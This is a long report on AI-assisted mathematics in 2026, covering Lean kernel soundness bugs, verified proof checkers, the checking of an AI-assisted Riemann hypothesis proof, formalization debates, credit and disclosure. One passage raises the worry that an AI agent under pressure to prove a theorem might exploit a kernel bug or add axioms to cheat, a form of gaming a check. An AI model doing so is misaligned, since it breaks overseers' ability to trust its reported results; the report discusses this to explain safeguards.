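Adding an axiom is another way to cheat, because Lean accepts axioms without proof. The axiom could even be the theorem itself. Comparator therefore checks which axioms the proof uses. Most of Mathlib needs only three: that two statements which imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that one can treat equivalent objects as equal when building a new collection from them.

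### Bugs in the kernel

Finally, the kernel checks whether the proof is valid. A soundness bug, which lets the kernel accept an invalid proof, is serious because a contradiction implies every statement, so anyone who can prove "False" in Lean can prove any other statement too.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. Lean accepted the disproof because its kernel omitted a necessary check. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

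Anyone can check a Lean proof a second time by exporting it and running it through an independently written checker. However, the main independent checker, nanoda, also accepted the false disproof. The version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had since fixed. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date.

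Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is more critical. Paulson, who created Isabelle, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. He blames soundness bugs on the complexity of kernels like Lean's, which handle several complicated kinds of definition directly. Isabelle and HOL Light start from a few simple axioms and construct these definitions outside the kernel, where a mistake can't create a contradiction. This takes much more work, and Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

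Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura had evidence for the opposing view. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in computer security to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Lean's later release notes described another false proof that both the kernel and nanoda accepted. An independent checker is therefore a safeguard, but two programs that implement the same complicated rules can fail on the same proof.

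De Moura stressed that the July bug was a programming mistake and that Lean's underlying logic was sound. Exploiting the bug also required bypassing Lean's normal way of processing definitions, so ordinary proofs are unlikely to have depended on it by accident. People worried that an AI agent under pressure to prove a theorem might look for such a bug instead. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an agent try this without being told to.

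### A checker with its own proof

Joachim Breitner, who works for the organization that develops Lean, decided that Lean needed a checker that had itself been proved reliable. Mario Carneiro had been working towards one for years with lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, and had found a soundness bug along the way. But the proof was still unfinished in the summer of 2026.

Breitner's first checker justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks' work with Claude, it could handle a good part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. The next version, con-leche, has a proof that covers the whole program, so it doesn't need to justify every step as it runs. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

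The proof uses a model that interprets everything in Lean as sets. A statement becomes a set, and a proof of the statement becomes a member of that set. "False" becomes the empty set, which has no members, so it can't have a proof. The theorem is that such a model exists for any collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts. If set theory is consistent, con-leche's checking method can therefore never accept a proof of "False".

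de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains what this leaves open. The proof assumes that the version of set theory it uses is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Lean's official kernel also checked the proof about con-leche, so there is some circularity. Finally, con-leche could still go wrong if the software that turns its code into a running program has a bug.

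To reduce this last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking method. Lean's and Rust's compilers are unlikely to share a bug, so it would be surprising if both versions accepted the same false proof.

The extra safety doesn't make checking slower. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, using 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Since October, Lean has included both verified checkers, nanoda and lean4lean, and one command runs a proof through all of them. By December, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test that ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, had 36 entries.

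### Checking the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived about five weeks after the verified checkers became part of Lean and eight days after Buzzard's post. The Lean and Mathlib communities organized their joint statement around the four questions.

The first question was unusually easy to answer because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed. In that definition, the hypothesis is that a complex number *s* has real part ½ whenever the zeta function is zero at *s*, *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* is not 1. The last condition looks unnecessary because the zeta function is infinite at 1, so it can't be zero there. But a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one at 1, and the definition excludes that point. A reader who knows this can see that the formal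 statement is the usual hypothesis.

On the second question, dozens of people compiled the project and obtained the same exported proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published one detailed set of results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 modules (files of code) compiled without errors.

The third question needed more care because the project could have used an altered copy of Mathlib. Sutherland confirmed that the project's 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. Two separate programs, Comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, then matched the theorem with a challenge file that used only Mathlib. The proof depends on just the three standard axioms.

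The challenge file and the parts of Mathlib it depends on contain 51,692 declarations, such as definitions and theorems, while the full proof contains 1,468,418. Most of the proof therefore doesn't affect what the theorem means, and nobody has to read that part to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly.

For the fourth question, people ran the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, through several checkers:

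| Checker | Result | Running time or finish |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel, file by file | accepted all 175,187 modules | finished about 18:17 UTC on November 20 |
| nanoda | accepted | 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, file by file | accepted all 175,187 modules | finished about 21:55 UTC on November 20 |
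| Lean's official kernel, on the exported proof | accepted | still running late on November 20, finished by the next day |

On five modules, lean4lean reached its default limit on computation steps, but it accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it used a kind of definition that they didn't yet support. The joint statement a day later reported that both checkers had accepted it.

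The theorem could now be wrong only if the experts misread a short definition or if several checkers, written in different programming languages, all missed the same error. Two of these checkers also have proofs that they can't accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent. A human referee could not have provided nearly this much certainty for a proof of this length.

### When the written proof is different

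A formal proof can establish a theorem without confirming the argument in the accompanying paper. If step 3 of the written proof is wrong, an AI translating it into Lean may find another way to reach the conclusion. Lean will then accept the new proof and the theorem will be true, but the paper will still contain the mistake.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) report in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to its written one. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a task that is harder in general than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no computer can solve. Their warning about relying on Lean to validate papers is sound, but the impossibility result matters less in practice because it concerns a method that would work on every possible text. A mathematician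 can still check whether a particular translation is faithful. The impossibility result also doesn't cast doubt on the Navier–Stokes theorem, which has its own formal proof.

Some newer tools try to check the written argument as well. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes AI agents that translate a statistics paper into Lean step by step and are not supposed to look for a different proof. Separate agents compare each formal statement with the paper before anyone tries to prove it. KAPPA then classifies each result as proved, proved if certain stated assumptions hold, faulty at a particular step, or unfinished. Wang tested it on early versions of three published papers that had later needed corrections, without telling it what the errors were. It found the known error in all three, as well as others that Wang confirmed by hand. Three papers is a very small test, but readers could not have learned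 where the arguments failed from a bare "checked in Lean".

*Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a similar division of work for turning research papers into Lean projects. Its agents also search Lean's library for existing definitions and tidy the finished proofs, which makes the code easier to reuse.

### The sphere-packing project

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved the eight-dimensional version of Kepler's sphere-packing problem. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project to formalize her proof, which she and Sidharth Hariharan started in March 2024. The team wrote a detailed plan in ordinary mathematics and worked through it piece by piece. The team also welcomed contributions from AI companies and revised the code to meet its own standards before adding it.

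Gauss, an AI system from one of these companies, Math, Inc., filled 30 gaps in the project, including a version of an integral that the team had struggled with for months. According to the team's account on the Lean community blog, the company shared some of the results and then sent no updates for more than two months. In February 2026 the team learned that Gauss had finished the whole proof. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that the final stage took five days.

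Hariharan told Scientific American that the team had planned to leave part of the work for an undergraduate thesis. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said that the company had not fully considered the consequences "in the excitement" and would be more careful in future. The project's leaders also worried about the code. *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) explains that AI-written proofs tend to be long and narrowly focused, and that there might be nobody willing to improve them once someone else had claimed credit for the theorem.

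In its announcement, *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), Math, Inc. promised to help keep the code usable and said that Gauss had already shortened it from 500,000 lines to about 200,000. But by October the original team had found that cleaning up the code was more trouble than it was worth. They threw it away and continued with their own version, still with plenty of help from AI.

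### Should AI formalize everything?

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven leading formalizers draw a broader lesson from this episode. They argue that when nobody doubts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics. That requires well-chosen definitions and results general enough to apply elsewhere. They think a bad formalization is worse than none, because it uses up money and discourages people from making a good one.

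In Anthropic's Fermat proof, Claude proved several deep theorems only in the special cases it needed, so a mathematician who wants to use Mazur's theorem more generally would have to prove the rest. Anthropic acknowledges that Mathlib would not yet accept most of the code in its current form. Buzzard praised the proof as evidence that AI-written formal mathematics was now "robust enough to be built upon". Six weeks later, he and his co-authors wrote that the code probably had little lasting value. The two judgments are compatible, because Claude built many layers of the proof on its own earlier work even though other people have little reason to build on it.

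Avigad and colleagues make an exception for new results. With Navier–Stokes, the formal proof helped settle whether the theorem was true, even though most of the written proof was incomprehensible. They also want nearly all of mathematics to have formal proofs eventually, but they disagree with the enthusiasts about speed and quality.

Jared Lichtman of Math, Inc. launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project in September 2026 to translate "all known math into formal code". He has talked about the next trillion lines, which would be about 400,000 times the size of Mathlib. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) argues that formalizing textbooks is expensive but makes every later formalization in the same field cheaper, because research papers rely on textbook results. Anthropic adds that mass formalization could find errors in published work and save referees time. Specialists took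 two months to find a serious gap in the first version of Wiles's proof, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

Mathematicians have also started to use autoformalization in their own research. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes learning Lean in a course with about ten hours of classes, which was enough for him to check later that AI had stated his theorems correctly. His long papers on differential equations often have five or six largely separate parts, and a mistake in one can ruin the rest. Formalizing each part as he goes gives him a secure point to return to, so he can take more risks with the next one. The code doesn't have to be elegant or useful to anyone else for this purpose.

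This seems to be the best answer to Avigad and colleagues, though it supports formalizing new work more than old work. Rushing to translate established mathematics is harder to justify while the software still has trouble with the size of existing projects. De Moura reports one repository that already has over 50 million lines and says people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. At the Riemann export's size per line, a billion lines would produce a file of roughly 3.6 terabytes. De Moura says the current method of running external checkers won't work at that scale. Lean will need more compact files and a way to recheck only what has changed.

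The harm done by a hasty first version depends on whether AI can later turn its poor code into a good library. The sphere-packing team's experience suggests that AI couldn't do this well in early 2026. The Riemann proof is more encouraging, since Anthropic's researchers and Claude replaced its 17 million lines with 76,000 in five days. They too rewrote the proof instead of trimming it. If rewriting becomes this cheap, a hasty first version will do less harm than Avigad and colleagues fear, but there will also be less reason to spend millions of dollars on one.

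## The debate over discovery, understanding and credit

A formal proof can settle whether a theorem is true. It doesn't show whether the result is new, why it holds or who deserves the credit. Arguments about AI often mix these questions up, although a result can do well on one and badly on another:

| Result | True and new? | Does anyone understand why it holds? | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
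| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | yes | the strategy, but not every case the computer checked | Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken |
| Ten Erdős problems, October 2025 | true but not new | yes | authors of the papers GPT-5 found |
| Unit distance counterexample, May 2026 | yes | yes, and experts have shortened the proof | OpenAI's model |
| No zeta zeros above 7/8, October 2026 | yes | yes, within two weeks | "OpenAI" |
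| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | yes | only in outline | Levent Alpöge and Claude |

### The four-colour proof and the aim of mathematics

Philosophers were already arguing about unreadable proofs in the 1970s. Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem by assuming that some map needs five colours and considering the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then spent about 1,200 hours showing that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest such map, so no map needs five colours.

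Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a mathematician must be able to survey a proof, checking every step, and that nobody could do this for the computer's part of the four-color proof. He imagined a community that trusts a genius called Simon so completely that it accepts "Simon says" as a step in a proof, and argued that relying on a computer has the same form. We have better reasons to trust the computer, but they come from experience with machines, so Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rests partly on experiment.

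Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying a proof is how people find out that they have one, not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken had only found a new way to check proofs. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out the same year that long hand calculations also depend on beliefs about the reliability of whoever does them. Human proofs can also be too long for one person. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI*, more than 100 researchers contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, which fills over 10,000 pages.

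These replies seem right about whether to believe a theorem, but William Thurston thought they missed what bothered people. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he wrote that few had doubted the four-colour theorem, but that people wanted to understand it as well as know it was true. He measured progress by how much mathematicians advance human understanding. In a later remark, quoted by a commenter in an online discussion of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, he described the product of mathematics as "clarity and understanding" rather than theorems by themselves.

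Thurston's argument drew partly on his own career. In the 1970s he proved theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) so quickly that other mathematicians left the subject. Plenty of good questions remained, but he had published answers without conveying the way of thinking behind them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent more time explaining his methods and left more of the theorems for others to prove.

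OpenAI's October release could have a similar effect on a much larger scale. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu recalls reading the section on group theory and finding "almost all the major open problems in my field".

One objection to Thurston is that truth is useful even without understanding. Once the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, for instance, computer scientists knew they could no longer use it to rule out faster algorithms, whether or not they had read the proof.

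Standards of understanding also change. Isaac Newton complained that algebraic methods were "so tedious and entangled as to produce nausea" and thought that people who relied on them could not really understand what they were doing. Mathematicians now find algebra natural. They may come to feel the same about some AI-produced arguments, though Newton's contemporaries could at least read the algebra line by line.

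### Do AI systems only recombine known methods?

There is a good case that AI results in mathematics rely heavily on existing methods. The unit distance construction, Claude's August result on the zeta function and the 7/8 theorem all did, although the last also introduced a new sieve. Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much" on the originality of the 7/8 theorem, but they add a question mark.

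Even the Riemann proof may fit this description. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching more moves than any person could.

The chess comparison is misleading. Long proofs have far too many possible steps to search by brute force, so Claude must have been very good at judging which ideas to try, a skill that would count as mathematical insight in a person.

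Human mathematicians also recombine known results. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that working with AI had shaken his idea of what makes a good mathematician. He now thought that most of his work was "putting together some facts that are known in standard ways", with an occasional creative step such as an analogy or a new definition.

Some experts see more than routine combination in the October results. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a space that looks flat close up) with a layered object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run average behaviour. OpenAI's model used this trick and two papers that had developed it to solve two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as they could be. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", according to Proofs and Prompts. So a proof that recombines known methods can still be creative,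 if the creative part is seeing where a method applies.

Other praise concerns the result more than the method. Frank Calegari described the 7/8 theorem as something "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis). Tim Santens had thought of it as "complete science fiction". These reactions show that the theorem was far beyond what experts expected, but its proof may rely on a few existing methods that were much more powerful than anyone had realized, rather than on a deep new idea.

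As people usually state it, the claim that AI "only recombines" can't be wrong. Every proof builds on earlier definitions and theorems, including Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. To mean anything, the claim has to rule something out. Three kinds of evidence would count against it:

- **Experts had the ingredients and failed to combine them.** The unit distance result is mixed evidence, because few experts had looked for a counterexample. The Riemann proof is stronger evidence. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both decades old, and many people had tried to carry arguments like Stepanov's over to the whole numbers. Using a chain of theta lifts in place of multiplicity was apparently new.
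- **Mathematicians adopt an AI system's concepts for other problems.** Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in the October release cite the 7/8 theorem and that it has already led to follow-up work. But a paper can use the theorem without using the new sieve, and two months is too short a time to judge whether a concept will last.
- **Experts can't tell the difference.** Researchers could give specialists human and AI proofs of similar difficulty, hide who wrote them and ask for ratings of originality. First Proof's referees did not know which system had written a solution, but they knew that no person had.

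Davis's criticism of the 2021 knot result was useful because it made a testable claim, that ordinary statistics could have found the same pattern. Terence Tao set a similar standard for the Riemann hypothesis in March 2026 when, according to Zador, he said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The proof doesn't seem to meet the first condition, but it may well meet the second.

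There is already strong evidence that AI can find combinations that the best human experts missed, but much weaker evidence that it can develop a new theory that changes how people think about a subject.

### What the Riemann proof has taught mathematicians

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case for anyone who thinks the purpose of a proof is understanding. Experts can't make sense of the outline of the argument in Alpöge's note. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the formal proof was the only reason to take it seriously.

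Alpöge at first said his written version was over 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke. The actual length is about 60,000 pages, which is still more than 60 times the length of Masullo's draft. Alpöge expects most of it to be unnecessary.

Several mathematicians objected to the way Alpöge released the proof. Romero (2026) collects their reactions in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Andrew Granville called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first. Brian Conrad found it "completely outrageous" to publish a proof without fully understanding it. Maksym Radziwiłł said the real question in mathematics is "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all. James Maynard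 was more hopeful, saying the proof could rank among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results" once people understand it.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs must be intelligible and shareable to do their job. Readers of an ordinary proof don't have to take anyone's word for the theorem, since in principle they can check the argument themselves. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines of code, so readers have to trust the checking software and the people who ran it. This is close to Tymoczko's worry about Simon.

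The comparison with trusting someone's word is overstated, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks using several independently written programs. Most mathematicians can do less to check a long proof outside their own field, where they usually rely on a few specialists. De Toffoli and Duede's argument about insight is stronger, because rerunning a checker doesn't explain anything.

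"Empty" is also too strong. Mathematicians no longer have to assume the hypothesis in thousands of theorems. They also know that a proof exists and roughly which methods it uses, which makes the search for a simpler one much more promising. But Kevin Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), was still accurate in late November.

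### Explaining the proof

The broad structure of the proof became clear quickly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. In simplified form it goes like this:

1. Take a weighted count of the primes up to *x* and subtract its expected value. If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, this difference would keep rising to roughly *x*^0.6 as *x* grew.
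2. Show that a suitable combination of such differences stays below about *x*^0.5 throughout certain long ranges. Each range runs from some number *Y* to *Y*^1.5, and there are such ranges with *Y* as large as one likes.
3. Show that the effect of the zero would have to be visible inside these ranges. At *x* = 10¹², for example, *x*^0.6 is about 16 million while *x*^0.5 is only 1 million. The zero therefore can't exist, and the same argument excludes every real part above ½.
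4. Use the symmetry of the zeros about the critical line to exclude real parts below ½.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the second step, which uses the chains of theta lifts. According to Torres's summary of his comments, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The 13 statements that Rubinstein's guide leaves unproved all belong to this step, although the guide's second version works through the simplest case in full.

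On December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short version of the other steps. This version needs an upper bound only for the average of a similar sum at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. The sum uses inert primes, which don't split in a chosen number system, such as 3 and 7 in the system with *i*² = −1. Holtz states that the paper doesn't derive the arithmetic bound it needs. Less than two weeks after the announcement, people had made the easier part of the proof much shorter, but the hardest part still had no complete explanation in ordinary mathematics.

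Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Despite this interest, Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the proof's ideas.

AI proofs can be easier to read than this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had worked through the 7/8 theorem by October 19, 13 days after its release. Like the experts who explained the unit distance proof, they had a written argument to start from.

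### The Leiden Declaration

Credit was a problem before these autumn results. In June 2026 a working group of 16 researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a conference in Leiden the previous September. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and over 3,000 people had signed it by late July.

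The working group asks mathematicians to disclose the automated tools they use and to take full responsibility for the correctness of their results and citations. Credit should go to people, not to automated systems. Because language models often fail to cite the work they draw on, mathematicians should also try to find those sources and say openly when they can't.

First Proof's referees later found that many AI solutions lacked adequate citations, which supports the group's concern. profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, replies that mathematical truths belong to humanity and that some loss of individual credit "may just be the price to pay" for faster progress. This overlooks readers, who use citations to find where an idea came from and where someone has explained it better. Poor attribution therefore also makes an AI proof harder to understand.

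Timothy Gowers attended the Leiden conference but didn't sign the declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he agrees with most of the declaration's recommendations for individual mathematicians but doubts that people must always get the credit. In the unit distance case, people had proved the theorems that the model used, and others explained its proof very well, but nobody credited a person with the solution. Gowers thinks this was right. If AI eventually finds problems, solves them and formalizes the proofs on its own, theorems may no longer belong to anyone, just as most stars aren't named after astronomers.

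Gowers is more worried that mathematical culture could disappear. He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but reviving the subject would take decades because nobody would know what to do with them. Something similar could happen slowly if AI removed people's motivation to spend years becoming experts.

He suggests rewarding explanation. If one person gets an AI to solve an important problem with a single prompt and another works out how to explain the solution, he thinks the second should get "the lion's share of the credit". Tao made a similar proposal in a 2026 lecture, which McBurnett quotes. Tao wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing results and finding the right proof to replace the first one.

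This would bring rewards closer to Thurston's idea of progress, but it may not preserve a role for people. Gowers himself asks why a future model couldn't write the ideal textbook for each reader. Rubinstein has already used AI models to help write his guide to the Riemann proof.

### What an author does

David Holmes, who co-wrote the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authorship traditionally "bundled together a lot of things", and that a language model can't do all of them. The left column below follows his examples, and the right column applies them to the Riemann proof.

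| What authorship usually implies | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| This person had the idea | Alpöge saw the link to Stepanov's method and credits Claude with the decisive idea about multiplicity |
| They wrote the text | Alpöge wrote the note, and Claude presumably wrote most of the code |
| They take responsibility and would be embarrassed by a mistake | Alpöge, although the checkers leave little room for a mistake |
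| They can answer further questions | Alpöge, but only in part, since he had not mastered much of the argument |
| Others can judge their ability by it | difficult, because Alpöge had a model that outsiders could not use |

The large AI companies have handled authorship differently. OpenAI has named no human authors on the results it has posted since the unit distance counterexample in May. Its August and October papers list "OpenAI" as the author, and a spokesperson said one of them was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI". Anthropic has listed Claude as the author, which goes directly against the declaration. Google DeepMind still names people, and in October dozens of its researchers signed a paper in *Science* with their academic co-authors.

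Henry Wilton objects that by refusing to name authors, OpenAI implies that mathematics "is no longer a human endeavour". A company byline does leave someone responsible for errors, and OpenAI withdrew or repaired some of its October proofs. But readers can't learn from the byline whom to ask about a particular step. Listing Claude gives more information about where the ideas came from, but Claude can't take responsibility in the way Holmes describes. DeepMind's practice is the best of the three on responsibility, provided the paper also explains what the AI did. The Navier–Stokes dispute was about what information had passed between two teams, so no choice of byline would have settled it.

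### Disclosing the use of AI

Most mathematicians who use AI don't work for these companies, and readers usually depend on them to disclose it. Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University checked every new preprint in two fields, classical analysis and representation theory, during one week in September. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, found the following:

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
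|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |

If all the statements were honest, between 35% and 91% of the papers used AI for the mathematics, depending on how many of the other 85 papers did. The true share is probably well above the minimum. Quanta Magazine reported that by late November, about half of all new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI. Johannes Schmitt, another co-author of the declaration, told the magazine that some authors are not truthful. He has seen people publish long technical papers outside their own field that show typical signs of bad AI writing but don't mention AI.

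De Bie also wrote to the authors about all 152 papers, asking for a statement or suggesting improvements. He received 33 replies, and several authors promised to add a statement. Some refused to name the model they had used. De Bie recommends naming the model, the sections or theorems it helped with, and whether it was used to explore ideas, write proofs or review them. He also says authors should disclose any money or early access they received from AI companies.

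In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements on AI use. Kretschmer begins the essay with such a statement, listing tasks such as checking facts and finding legal precedents and stating that a person wrote all the text. Springer has told at least one editorial board that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026.

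Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, goes further. A person must take responsibility for each paper, often under the byline "Contributed by" instead of as its author. Contributors must disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of the paper they understand. These rules separate several of the roles on Holmes's list, and someone in Alpöge's position could follow them without claiming to understand the whole proof. But the rules still rely on contributors to admit what they don't understand, which is hard while hiring and promotion depend on the papers that carry their names.

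## How a small specialty became an industry

Researchers in this field started their own conference, Artificial Intelligence and Theorem Proving (AITP), ten years before OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a single problem. It first met in April 2016 in Obergurgl, Austria. The organizers were Thomas Hales, whose team had recently finished the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture; Stephan Schulz, who wrote the prover E; and Cezary Kaliszyk and Josef Urban, who connected proof libraries to automated provers. They had a good prover, large libraries and a known bottleneck, which largely explains why the first neural networks chose lemmas for E.

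### What each group brought

Researchers at Google brought deep learning to the field, along with the computers to run it. One of them, Christian Szegedy, co-wrote both *DeepMath* and *HOList*. Elsewhere the work started as a sideline. According to Quanta Magazine, DeepMind began trying to solve mathematical problems in 2018 and François Charton in 2019. Charton and a handful of others first chose problems with known solutions to see whether the techniques worked.

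From 2021, the MATH-AI workshops met alongside the big machine learning conferences. Many attendees worked on language models and wanted a hard test of reasoning. School competitions suited them better than proof libraries because the problems were short, familiar and easy to score, and contest benchmarks soon dominated the field.

The volunteers who built Mathlib were mostly interested in mathematics itself. They contributed definitions that other mathematicians recognized. Without those definitions, nobody could have confirmed so quickly that the Riemann hypothesis had been formalized correctly. In 2023 Leo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich set up the Lean FRO, a nonprofit that pays engineers to develop Lean. By then, mathematical societies were also considering their role. The National Academies' *Roles for Stakeholders* (2023) records a panel with speakers from the American Mathematical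 Society and two mathematics institutes.

Larger sums followed:

| Date | Recipient or program | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AIMO Prize, from the trading firm XTX Markets | $10 million | prizes for publicly shared models that solve Olympiad problems |
| December 2024 | AI for Math Fund, from Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX Markets | $9.2 million at launch; $18 million awarded to 29 projects in September 2025 | software, datasets and research that companies might neglect |
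| September 2025 | Axiom Math | $64 million from investors | a prover that works in Lean |
| November 2025 | Harmonic | $120 million from investors | development of Aristotle |

The US government also supported the field. In 2025 its military research agency, DARPA, started expMath, a program to develop an AI "co-author" for mathematicians. The same year, the National Science Foundation funded the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM) at Carnegie Mellon University.

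The prizes and grants mostly supported work that other people could use, but they were small by the companies' standards. The AI for Math Fund's first grants averaged about $620,000, while OpenAI's search for a Navier–Stokes proof cost several million dollars.

### Why companies pay for mathematics

To train a model on a task, a company needs a way to tell good work from bad. In mathematics, a program can compare an answer with a known one, and Lean can check a proof, so the company can reward millions of attempts without paying anyone to read them. ICARM's director, Jeremy Avigad, told Quanta Magazine that companies see combining machine learning's insights with the precision of mathematics as the key to general intelligence.

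Mathematics is also good publicity. Hart (2026) argues in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated* that companies chose it, as they had chosen chess, because people regard it as the ultimate intellectual challenge, so solving a famous problem persuades investors to put money in and politicians not to regulate. The Conversation's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) notes that OpenAI was planning a stock market launch, reportedly at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, when it released its October results.

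Companies probably want both a training ground and publicity. A company that wanted only a training ground would have little reason to spend millions on the Navier–Stokes problem in particular, and publicity alone would hardly explain an attempt at 4,000 problems, most of them unknown to the public.

### Mathematicians move to the companies

Many people have moved to the companies attracting investment. A few months after publishing the proof about Nesterov's method, Ernest Ryu took leave from the University of California, Los Angeles, to work at OpenAI. Charton joined Axiom Math, and the number theorist Ken Ono left academia to join it too. Szegedy went to Math, Inc., as did Jesse Han, who had led the work on PACT.

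Some mathematicians who stayed at universities got access through collaborators. Ravi Vakil and two colleagues worked with two people then at DeepMind to prove a result in algebraic geometry using FullProof, a DeepMind system that the public can't use. Mathematicians without such contacts have to wait for a release, and even a few days' wait can matter. OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it began training its new internal model on August 28, 2026. It published the model's Navier–Stokes proof 11 days later, and by September 21 the model had solved more than 100 other open problems.

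Secret models do less damage in mathematics than in an experimental science, because anyone can check a proof without the model that found it. But outsiders can't check how the model performs. OpenAI says most of its October results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). To test this, someone would have to run the same prompts on the same model many times and count the failures. OpenAI says it is working to release the model, but the solutions are now online, so a fair test would also have to keep the model off the internet.

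### The advisory group's requests

A week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. In *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, Howlett describes the declaration as a sign of growing alarm about the technology industry's effect on mathematics.

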